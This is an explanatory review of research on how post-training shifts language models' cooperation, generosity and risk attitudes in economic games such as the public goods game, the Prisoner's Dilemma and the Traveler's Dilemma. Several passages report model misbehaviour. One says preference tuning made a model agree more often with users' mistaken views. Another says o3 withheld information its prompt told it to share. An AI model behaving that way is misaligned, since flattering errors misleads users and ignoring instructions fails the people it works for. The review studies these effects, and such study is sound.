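The Traveler's Dilemma adds to the doubt. Two players each claim a number of points, and both receive the lower of the two claims. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gains a bonus and the higher claimant loses the same amount. With claims from 2 to 9 and a bonus of 1.7, two claims of 9 earn 9 points each. A player who drops to 8 earns 9.7 and leaves the other with 6.3. Claiming one point less than the other player earns more than matching them whenever their claim is above the minimum. If the game is played once, the only equilibrium is therefore for both players to claim 2, although both would earn more with high claims.

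Here post-training moved the models away from that equilibrium. At the smallest bonus, claims averaged 40 for base models, 67 for SFT models and 63 for Aligned models, on a scale from 0 (the lowest claim) to 100 (the highest). SFT raised claims in six model families and lowered them in Nemotron-Cascade.

If high claims count as cooperative, this result contradicts those from the other games. This may be because some base models favour a label for its position. SmolLM2's base model cooperated more than 99% of the time in all five games in the first table but claimed only about 4 out of 100. *CoopShift* builds on the experimental framework in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which labelled the cooperative choice in the public goods game A0 and the highest claim in the Traveler's Dilemma A3. With labels in that order, a model that always chose the first one would look extremely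 generous in the public goods game and extremely cautious in the Traveler's Dilemma. Running the base models again with the labels reversed would test this.

### The memory curse

Liu, Li and colleagues found that a longer record of past rounds often makes models cooperate less, even though players need some record to reward cooperation. They tested seven post-trained models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-OSS-120B, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game, the trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Each game lasted up to 500 rounds, and the models saw between 0 and 80 previous rounds.

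In the public goods game, six of the seven models contributed less than 12% of the time when they saw no history, but all seven contributed between 44% and 100% of the time when they could see two rounds. Cooperation then declined as the history grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, a pattern that Liu, Li and colleagues call the memory curse. It stayed at 95% or more in the other ten.

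| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 83% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 51% | 10% |

Liu, Li and colleagues tested whether the prompt's length or its content was responsible. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested, though the recovery was smaller when they put back more of the real rounds. Length can't be the whole cause, since these prompts were just as long as the originals.

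They also paired an agent that saw two past rounds with one that saw 80. The agent that saw 80 cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout in the trust game. Both agents were copies of the same model playing the same game, so the difference came from how many past rounds each saw.

As the record grew, words about trust and cooperation became rarer in the models' written reasoning, falling by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common. In the combinations that kept cooperating, the reasoning also referred more to the long term. This is only a correlation, because a model may write a rationale that suits a choice it was already likely to make. Two interventions provide stronger evidence that the reasoning affects cooperation. Removing the written reasoning often reduced the decline in cooperation, and fine-tuning Mistral 7B on forward-looking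 reasoning largely reversed it.

None of these tests establishes that the models hold a grudge, because a model might be continuing the most common move in the record. Replacing defections with cooperation would change its behaviour in that case too. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found signs of such copying in Llama 3 8B (*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, 2026). When they labelled the moves "Circle" and "Square", the model gave 85% to 93% of its probability to whichever move kept recurring in the record.

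Liu, Du and colleagues also tested public goods decisions that the prompt described as the last round, when a self-interested player should ignore the past. Showing the record of earlier rounds still lowered contributions by an average of 16 points for SFT models and 12 for Aligned models. The effect varied widely between model families, but it suggests that the models react to what has happened as well as, or instead of, working out what will happen next.

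### Is the change due to SFT or to preference tuning?

*The Memory Curse* had no base models for comparison, but *CoopShift* does. The table shows how much cooperation changed, in percentage points, when the visible record grew from two rounds to forty. Each figure is an average over the six games other than the Traveler's Dilemma.

| Model family | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (DPO) | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
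| SmolLM2 (DPO) | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| Zephyr (DPO) | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Tülu 3 (DPO) | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| DeepSeekMath (GRPO) | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 (RLHF) | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade (RLHF) | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| **Average** | **−1.2** | **−8.1** | **−10.9** |

SFT made the average decline 6.9 points larger. The 95% interval, based on the spread across the seven families, is about 0.2 to 13.7 points, so it only just excludes zero. The step from SFT to Aligned added 2.8 points, but the interval runs from a decline about 6.9 points larger to one about 1.2 points smaller. Preference tuning and the other late-stage methods may have strengthened the memory curse, but seven families are too few to be sure.

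The small average change among base models is also partly an artefact, because a model that chooses the same action 99% of the time can't respond to a longer record. SFT may have taught such models to use the record in the first place, rather than amplifying a memory curse they already had. The two base models with clear declines, InternLM2's base model and the Qwen3 model behind Nemotron-Cascade, went in opposite directions after post-training.

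These are also the only two families that used RLHF, and its effect differed between them. Compared with SFT, RLHF made the decline 8.8 points steeper in Nemotron-Cascade, the largest such change in the table, but only 0.5 points steeper in InternLM2. In the easiest public goods setting, RLHF raised InternLM2's contributions by 8 points and lowered Nemotron-Cascade's by 13.

Nvidia, which developed Nemotron-Cascade, released six checkpoints from the model's post-training. Liu, Du and colleagues used these and the Qwen3 base model to follow that family through seven stages. The later stages used reinforcement learning (RL) on other tasks. The figures are average cooperation rates in the same six games.

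| Checkpoint | One-shot | Last 2 rounds visible | Last 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% |
| SFT | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% |
| RLHF | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| Instruction-following RL | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| Mathematics RL | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| Code RL | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% |
| Software-engineering RL | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% |

RLHF raised cooperation by 12 points in one-shot decisions but lowered it by 7 points in repeated play with a long record. The next stage raised cooperation in all three conditions, including by 17 points with forty rounds visible, although it rewarded the model only for obeying explicit constraints on its responses. With forty rounds visible, the final model cooperated about as often as the base model, so comparing only those two would have missed the fall and recovery in between. The final model's cooperation still dropped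 more between two visible rounds and forty, by 10 points compared with 6 for the base model.

Similar gaps between one-shot and repeated play appear across the seven families. Aligned models contributed 8.6 points more than SFT models in one-shot public goods decisions, but 0.8 points less in repeated play with forty rounds visible. Because the families differed so much, it's safer to say that the advantage disappeared than that it reversed. The change was clearer in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where Aligned models went from 2.7 points ahead to 7.3 points behind, and all seven families shifted in the same direction. The one-shot prompts left out both the record of earlier rounds and any mention of future ones, so either omission could explain the difference.

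Studies of other behaviour also suggest that much of the effect of post-training comes from SFT. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the positions that models take on value-laden questions and found that SFT largely sets them, while preference tuning on widely used datasets changes them little. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets express similar values, so models learn little about values from comparing them. When the researchers built pairs with a wider gap in values, preference tuning could override the positions that SFT had set. The small average effect of late-stage training in *CoopShift* may likewise reflect developers' choice of data. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that neither DPO nor later reinforcement learning systematically changed how Olmo 3 models make risky choices.

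*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that DPO more than doubled how often Olmo 3 7B agreed with users' mistaken views. In *CoopShift*, the model's DPO checkpoint contributed 8 points more than its SFT checkpoint in the easiest public goods setting, but it cooperated slightly less in the common-pool game and almost never in the donation game. Training that makes a model more agreeable to its user evidently does not necessarily make it generous to other players, which weakens the approval explanation for this model.

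### Dictator and ultimatum games

No study appears to have followed one model from base to SFT to preference tuning in the dictator or ultimatum game. The closest is Chan and colleagues' 2023 comparison of GPT-3 models with and without instruction tuning, which used written scenarios and multiple-choice answers. Larger tuned models were more likely than smaller ones to recommend an equal split in the dictator game, to reject stingy offers in the ultimatum game and to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Size made little difference among the untuned models.

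Chan and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning plays a crucial role. Their results concern single decisions, so they don't contradict *CoopShift*'s findings about repeated play. But the study compares trends across model sizes, which is weaker evidence than comparing the same model before and after training, and it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of later training. Telling the tuned models that a game was one-shot or infinitely repeated made no significant difference.

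The newer models in *CoopShift* do respond to the horizon in some games. Given identical records, they more often limited what they took from the common pool when told that another round was likely than when told that the current round was the last. The increase was 6 points for base models, 14 for SFT models and 25 for Aligned models. In the public goods game, the same change in instructions had almost no effect on average.

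Other research on these games has mostly tested finished models. The literature review in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), for example, names only GPT-3.5 and a preview version of GPT-4. Some researchers nonetheless name RLHF as the cause of the models' behaviour. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) had GPT-4o bargain in the ultimatum game under assigned roles such as "greedy" and "fair", and attributed its departures from human behaviour to RLHF because they persisted when the prompts were reworded. Rewording can rule out a quirk of one prompt, but it can't show whether the departures came from RLHF, SFT or pretraining.

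### Are chat models still nicer than humans?

*CoopShift* doesn't directly contradict Fontana and colleagues' finding that some chat models cooperate more than people, because it compares models with their own earlier versions. A model can become less cooperative through training and still cooperate more than a typical person.

In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's 50-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, three chat models, Llama 3 70B and the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, cooperated with copies of themselves in every round. They did so even though the prompt told them to maximise their own total payoff and stated that the equilibrium is for both players to defect. A payoff goal, which *CoopShift*'s prompts also contained, therefore doesn't by itself make models defect. Over many rounds, cooperation can bring a player a higher total payoff than defection.

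However, the models' cooperation seems to have had little to do with such a calculation. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" in an otherwise neutral prompt, the three models' cooperation rates fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. In six randomly generated social dilemmas with the same neutral labels, the rates ranged from 0% to 39%. A model that cooperates more than people do when a move is called "Cooperate" may not do so when it has to judge the move by its payoffs.

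That response to the word apparently comes from pretraining. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B by reading off which move each layer favoured. In both versions, the preference for cooperation peaked in the late layers. The base model kept that preference to the end and assigned almost all its probability to cooperating. In the post-trained version, the last layer lowered the probability of cooperating to about 39%. Post-training thus weakened an existing tendency to cooperate, in line with *CoopShift*'s average result. However, the comparison covered only one small model and used plain text instead of the chat format.

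Playing against copies can also exaggerate small differences between checkpoints, because the copies respond to each other's moves. Suppose two copies of a model each cooperate with probability 0.95 after the partner cooperates and 0.20 after the partner defects. Their long-run cooperation rate q satisfies q = 0.95q + 0.20(1 − q), which gives 80%. If training lowers the two probabilities by 5 and 10 points, to 0.90 and 0.10, the cooperation rate falls by 30 points, to 50%.

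In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos' experiment, the three larger models kept cooperating when paired with each other, but every pairing with Llama 3 8B ended in mutual defection. The 8B model had cooperated in only about 2% of rounds against copies of itself.

*CoopShift*'s results may not apply to GPT-4-class systems, because its largest models have 8 billion parameters and Llama 3 8B behaved differently from the larger models. A forum post, *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, describes about 10,000 repeated games among more than 100 models, in which smaller models defected more than larger ones from the same series. However, larger models do not always cooperate more. In *The Memory Curse*'s public goods game with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B contributed in every round, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B contributed in 4% of them.

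## Do models trained to reason cooperate less?

Reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 usually cooperated less than ordinary chat models from the same developers, most clearly in one-shot games. But in tests of newer models, some ordinary models also defect in one-shot dilemmas, and the leading reasoning models cooperate readily with a partner who keeps cooperating.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Most leading developers now train models to do this well in an added stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards something quite different from what RLHF does.

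### Rewarding answers that a program can check

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, or code has to pass a set of tests, a program checks the result and gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer therefore doesn't need raters or a reward model.

GRPO, the relative of PPO described earlier, is a common way to learn from such scores. It gives each answer i in a group an advantage

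Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers, including the reasoning, and lowers it for every token in the other six. If six of the eight are correct, the advantages become 0.58 and −1.73, so each answer with the rarer result always gets the larger adjustment. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

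GRPO can also use scores from a reward model, so this stage differs from RLHF in where the score comes from. Raters may reward a considerate tone or a fair-sounding proposal. A checker rewards those qualities only if they lead to the correct result. It doesn't penalize generosity either, but a model trained this way may come to treat any prompt as a problem with one right answer. In a one-shot social dilemma, the textbook answer is to defect.

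Narrow rewards can have side effects of this kind. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment that tried to reduce sycophancy by rewarding correct true-or-false verdicts. Afterwards the model called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%.

### GPT-4o with and without written steps

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested how an ordinary chat model chooses when it has to reason first. GPT-4o played a one-shot public goods game in a group of four. Each player could keep 100 points or contribute them all, and the game doubled the contributions and divided them equally. Contributing therefore left a player 50 points worse off than keeping the points, but if everyone contributed, each ended with 200.

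When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado then made it write a fixed number of reasoning steps before its conclusion. Its cooperation rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and was 33% with fifteen. In another condition, they showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again, which reduced cooperation by 58%.

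The result for reflection is harder to interpret, because a request to answer again can suggest that the first answer was wrong. Chat models often change their answers in response to such hints, as Sharma and colleagues found when users asked "Are you sure?" The fifteen-step result doesn't have this problem.

### Four pairs of models

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developer, running each game 100 times. Each cell lists the ordinary model's result first.

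| Models | Share given, dictator game | Cooperation, Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Claude's behaviour barely changed in the two social dilemmas. DeepSeek V3 defected in almost every Prisoner's Dilemma without any special training to reason, so a model can defect without such training.

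Averages can also mislead in the dictator game. R1's average gift matched the 28.3% average that Engel found for people, but R1 gave nearly the same amount every time. GPT-4o split the money equally in 99% of trials, while o1 varied more and gave nothing in 16%.

Compared with GPT-4o, o1 was also less likely to give up points to punish others. In one game, a player took points from a third participant, and the model could spend 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. The DeepSeek and Claude pairs showed no consistent pattern across the punishment games.

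Li and Shirado suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback produces the generous first response, and that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive approach from games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They tested no base models, so their data can't show where GPT-4o's generosity came from.

### Mixed groups

In a ten-round version, Li and Shirado formed groups of four from every combination of GPT-4o and o1. They told the models only that future interactions were uncertain. A group whose four players always contribute gains 4,000 points in total over the game. Groups of four GPT-4o players gained 3,932 on average, and groups of four o1 players gained 740.

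In mixed groups, the two models' behaviour converged as the rounds went on. GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed more, but GPT-4o changed more. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50%. o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions, but the more o1 players a group had, the less the group earned.

### When players can punish and reward

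In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models defend cooperation by rewarding or punishing each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, every player first chose between two groups, one with sanctions and one without, and then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on each other. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took away three.

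Sanctions can make contributing worthwhile even for a selfish player. If all seven players join the group with sanctions, each contributed token returns 0.23 to its owner, so contributing all 20 means a net loss of 15.4 tokens. A player who contributes nothing loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token to punish them.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Decisions to give 5 or less | Chose group with sanctions |
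|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. All four ordinary models sustained cooperation, while o1-mini's contributions collapsed toward zero. The other reasoning models either swung between extreme contributions or settled on a moderate one.

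The three versions of o3-mini don't support a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation, because average contributions rose with the effort setting. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each of o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini. Players in the high-effort o3-mini run earned an average of 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 each would have earned if everyone had contributed nothing and used no sanctions.

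The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. People assigned 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token, whereas every model used rewards more than punishments, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all.

### Is it the writing or the training?

A reasoning model both writes more before answering and has had different training, so comparing GPT-4o with o1 can't separate the two.

Li and Shirado's GPT-4o experiment isolates the effect of written reasoning because it used the same model throughout. *The Memory Curse* also found that removing written reasoning often softened the decline in cooperation as the record grew. But writing doesn't always make a model more selfish. For example, Llama 3.3 70B contributed almost everything in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, where every model had to justify its decisions in writing.

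Writing out reasoning can even increase cooperation. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o never defected in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without a reasoning step. When the researchers flipped the payoffs, it defected 70% of the time without the step but only 35% with it. In its reasoning, the model identified the game as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and followed the usual advice to cooperate. Written reasoning may therefore lead models to follow the advice in their training text for a familiar game, which would favour defection in one-shot games and cooperation in repeated ones.

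Another way to test the effect of written reasoning is to switch a model's thinking mode on and off, and the effects are small. Turning it on lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation by only 4 to 6 percentage points in Li and Shirado's two social dilemmas. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in ten cooperation games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% and 26.5% of the time. The versions without thinking also wrote visible reasons, so the test measures the effect of extra thinking, not the effect of writing reasons compared with writing none.

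Affonso concludes that which company developed a model predicts its cooperation better than its reasoning ability does, but this conclusion needs some caution. The study lists the two least cooperative models, GPT-5 nano (1.5%) and GPT-5 mini (6.3%), as models without thinking, although OpenAI built both as reasoning models. The most cooperative, Claude Opus 4.6 (71.5%), played only against fixed strategies, while GPT-5 nano also played against other models. Different opponents can't explain the whole gap, though, because after a partner cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 nano 2%.

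Isolating the effect of training requires checkpoints from before and after it. *CoopShift* has one suitable family, DeepSeekMath, whose last training stage used GRPO. Every checkpoint wrote a rationale before choosing, which kept the request for reasons constant as the amount of training varied. Besides the steep fall in public goods contributions described earlier, GRPO cut cooperation from 54% to 9% in the common-pool game and from 46% to 17% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, at the payoffs most favourable to cooperation and with forty rounds visible. In the Assurance game, where joining pays if enough others join, the rate stayed at about 88%, so the model still coordinated even though it sacrificed less often. DeepSeekMath is a single model with 7 billion parameters, though, and other models may respond differently.

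### Newer models

Recent models usually defect in one-shot games. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and all but GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that modern models mostly defect in four social dilemmas unless something such as repetition supports cooperation. The models that mostly defected included two without special reasoning training, and *CoopEval* contrasts this result with the two 2025 studies.

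Models that defect may still cooperate if given a reason to. When Kundu and colleagues told the models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. Most of them treated the similarity score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier, cooperation then has an expected value of 8p, where p is the similarity, and defection is worth 5, so cooperating is better when p exceeds 62.5%. The six models reached full cooperation at similarities between 60% and 80%.

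This reasoning is controversial, because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause a separate player to cooperate. GPT-5.4 mini rejected the reasoning and defected even at 100%. The models that cooperated mostly justified cooperating by their own payoff and seldom mentioned the players' combined payoff.

Results from repeated games are more favourable. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3.5 in the earlier generation. The newer models responded strongly to their partner's behaviour, cooperating in 91% of rounds with a generous program and 18% with an exploitative one.

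De Melo and colleagues also changed the payoffs so that cooperating was best for each player whatever the other did. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were copying a defecting partner, while the newer ones always cooperated. The newer models still outperformed the older ones even with their thinking reduced, which suggests training contributed. But the two generations also differ in size, data and preference tuning, and only the newer models had to explain every move in the main experiment.

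The newer models behaved differently from one another in the last round. With a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression.

### Is free-riding a mistake?

Keeping its points in a one-shot public goods game is the correct choice for a model whose goal is to maximise its own total, but a player who cares about the group could do the same arithmetic and contribute. Li and Shirado's prompt did not specify a goal, so the goal came from the models. The last step in one of GPT-4o's five-step plans, for example, was to make sure that the choice served its self-interest.

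Free-riding is harder to justify when the game is repeated. In Li and Shirado's game, a player earns 200 points a round if all four contribute, 250 as the only free-rider and 100 if nobody contributes. By the formula given earlier, permanent retaliation can sustain full cooperation if the chance of another round is at least (250 − 200)/(250 − 100), or one-third. The o1 groups missed most of the gain from full cooperation. No o1 player could have fixed this by contributing alone, so the groups failed to reach the better equilibrium even though each player's choices may have been sound.

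In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by the other copies, and instructed them to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. A copy lost nothing by sharing, so it had no selfish reason to withhold information. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

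To find out why, Yadav and colleagues had a program play one side of the exchange at a time. When the program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, which showed that it could ask for information and finish tasks. When the program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. It failed to do what the prompt asked, even though this brought it no benefit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, reached 99% in the same condition. For models that withheld information, a small bonus for each truthful answer improved cooperation.

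## Does post-training make models averse to financial risk?

Training on ethical answers made one small chat model bet and invest less, but the experiment did not use RLHF, and caution is only one possible explanation for the results. A more precise study found risk aversion in all twelve chat models it tested, but it included no base models for comparison. A comparison of Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after preference tuning found no systematic effect on risky choices.

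Post-training could plausibly make models averse to financial risk, because raters probably prefer answers that warn about losses to answers that urge a gamble. Training on those preferences could make a model more cautious in its own choices, just as training it to give agreeable answers might make it more generous.

### Fifty models and five tests

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models five tests of their attitude to risk and repeated each test 100 times. (This is Shumiao Ouyang, not the Ouyang who led the InstructGPT study.) Two tests ask the model to describe itself, first as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, and then on a scale from 0 (completely unwilling to take risks) to 10 (very willing). The other three ask for a choice:

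- **Bet:** The model has 10 dollars and decides how much to bet, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount.
- **Menu of gambles:** The model picks one of six coin flips, numbered here from 1 to 6. The first pays 28 either way, the second pays 24 or 36, and the last pays 2 or 70. The expected payoff rises from 28 to 36 along the menu.
- **Index fund:** The model divides 100 dollars between a stock index fund, with an average return of 9.08% and a standard deviation of 17.93%, and a Treasury bond, with 4.25% and 1.98%. It answers on a scale from 0 (nothing in the fund) to 10 (everything).

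The models differed widely, and their self-descriptions often didn't match their choices. GPT-4 described itself as risk-neutral in 84% of its answers, which should mean that only the expected payoff affects its choices. But its average choice from the menu of gambles was 1.22, so it usually took the guaranteed 28. In Mei and colleagues' game with the hidden bomb, however, GPT-4 made the risk-neutral choice. Zephyr 7B described itself as risk-averse 99% of the time, yet its average of 8.11 on the 0-to-10 scale was the highest of all 50 models.

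Across the whole group, self-descriptions predicted choices in the expected direction, but more accurately in some tests than in others. The models also kept roughly the same order when the stakes rose tenfold or a hundredfold. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable "risk persona". Their evidence is stronger for stability within one test than for a single attitude to risk across all tests.

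The more risk-averse models also tended to rank higher for safety on a public leaderboard, but risk aversion explained only about 9% of the variation in safety rank. The correlation could also arise because developers who train heavily for safety differ in other ways, so Ouyang and colleagues ran an experiment.

### Training Mistral on ethical answers

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on a public set of questions and answers meant to teach harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. In a typical example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant declines to help. The set has 58 items on harmlessness, 59 on helpfulness and 61 on honesty. The researchers trained one version of the model on each group and another on all 178 items.

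| Version | Called itself risk-averse | Willingness to take risks (0–10) | Bet, out of $10 | Gamble chosen (1–6) | Index fund (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 6.28 | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 100% | 6.27 | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 100% | 7.02 | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 100% | 6.03 | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| Combined | 100% | 4.05 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

The combined version became more cautious on every test. The other three called themselves risk-averse every time, but two of them put more money into the index fund than the original model did. The helpful version even rated itself more willing to take risks. An experimenter who relied only on the first column would have reported a complete shift to risk aversion in all four versions.

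The starting point in that column is also uncertain. The original model calls itself risk-loving in 54 of 100 answers in one of the study's tables, but in only 4% of answers in another.

The bet has a different problem, because its wording allows two readings. If the winnings come on top of the stake, each dollar bet gains 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = 0.155 dollars on average. If the payout includes the stake, each dollar bet loses 0.67 − 0.33 × 1.5 = 0.175 dollars on average, so even a risk-neutral player should bet nothing. Part of the fall from 5.65 to 1.05 could therefore reflect a change in how the model read the question. The index fund test doesn't have this ambiguity, and the combined version's score on it fell by 2.35 points, about half as much.

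### Telling the models to take risks

Ouyang and colleagues next began the prompt with an instruction such as "You are a risk-loving agent." The original model bet more than 8 dollars when told to be risk-loving and less than 2 when told to be risk-averse. The combined version bet nothing in either case, and its index fund score stayed between 3.4 and 3.9 whatever the instruction. The researchers take this as evidence of a lasting aversion to risk that prompts can't easily override.

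In the menu of gambles, the combined version's choices look more like a fixed answer than a preference. It chose the second gamble every time, whether the prompt told it to love risk, avoid risk or ignore it. A model with a strong dislike of risk should pick the guaranteed 28 when told to be risk-averse, as the harmless version did every time.

Training on ethical answers did not always make a model resist instructions. When the instruction changed from risk-averse to risk-loving, the harmless version raised its bet from $0.10 to $9, a larger change than the original model's. Even the combined version raised its rating of its own willingness to take risks from 4.08 to 6.22 on the 0-to-10 scale.

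### Forecasts from earnings calls

To test whether the change would matter in practice, Ouyang and colleagues ran the five versions on 9,348 transcripts of earnings calls held by large American companies between 2015 and 2019. The model classified each passage by how the company planned to change its capital spending over the next year. A substantial increase scored 1, an increase 0.5, a decrease −0.5 and a substantial decrease −1. "No change" and "no information is provided" both scored 0. Each call's score was the average over its passages.

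| Version | Mean score | Standard deviation | Link with spending two quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.061 |
| Harmless | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.452 |
| Helpful | 0.043 | 0.051 | 0.403 |
| Honest | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.535 |
| Combined | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.297 (not significant) |

Ouyang and colleagues interpret the fall from 0.124 to 0.001 as excessive caution that could lead companies to invest too little. But a pessimistic forecaster would predict cuts, which score below zero, and at least half of the combined version's scores were exactly zero. "No information" also counts as zero, so the model may have stopped guessing when a passage didn't mention spending plans. Training for honesty could well have that effect, and the honest version's mean was almost as low.

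The last column gives the change in later spending associated with a one-point rise in the score, after accounting for the company's size, cash flow and other characteristics. The figures for the versions trained on a single quality are seven to nine times the original's, partly because those versions' scores vary much less. Multiplying each figure by the standard deviation of the scores gives a fairer comparison: 0.007 for the original, 0.020 for harmless, 0.021 for helpful, 0.014 for honest and 0.004 for combined. By that measure, training on one quality made the forecasts two to three times as informative, and only the combined training made them worse. The combined version was also trained on three times as many examples, so it is unclear whether the mixture or the amount of training was responsible.

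The result for GPT-4o is the strongest reason to doubt that risk aversion lowered the forecasts. When Ouyang and colleagues gave it the same combined training, its attitude to risk barely changed, but its forecasts also fell to nearly zero.

### Did ethics make the model cautious?

The experiment compares Mistral before and after training, but the training was SFT on example answers, with no preference comparisons, reward model or reinforcement learning. The original Mistral was also already a chat model, although the study calls it a "base model". The results therefore show the effect of a little extra SFT on a post-trained model and can't be attributed to RLHF.

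It is also unclear whether the training made Mistral more ethical. Ouyang and colleagues measured ethics with questions that offer one good answer and one bad one, so a model that guesses gets about half right. The original Mistral scored 56% on harmlessness, 50% on helpfulness and 47% on honesty, while the combined version scored between 95% and 100%. Because the original scores were close to guessing, the model may have learned how to answer this kind of question as well as, or instead of, acquiring better values.

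The training seems to have changed other abilities too. Mistral's accuracy at judging whether a text is positive or negative fell from 70% to 17%, and its accuracy on riddles fell from 33% to 10%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the drop in sentiment accuracy may have made the model more pessimistic. The two drops together could also mean that the training damaged the model. The study lacks a control that would help separate these explanations, such as another copy of the model fine-tuned on 178 answers in the same style about morally neutral subjects.

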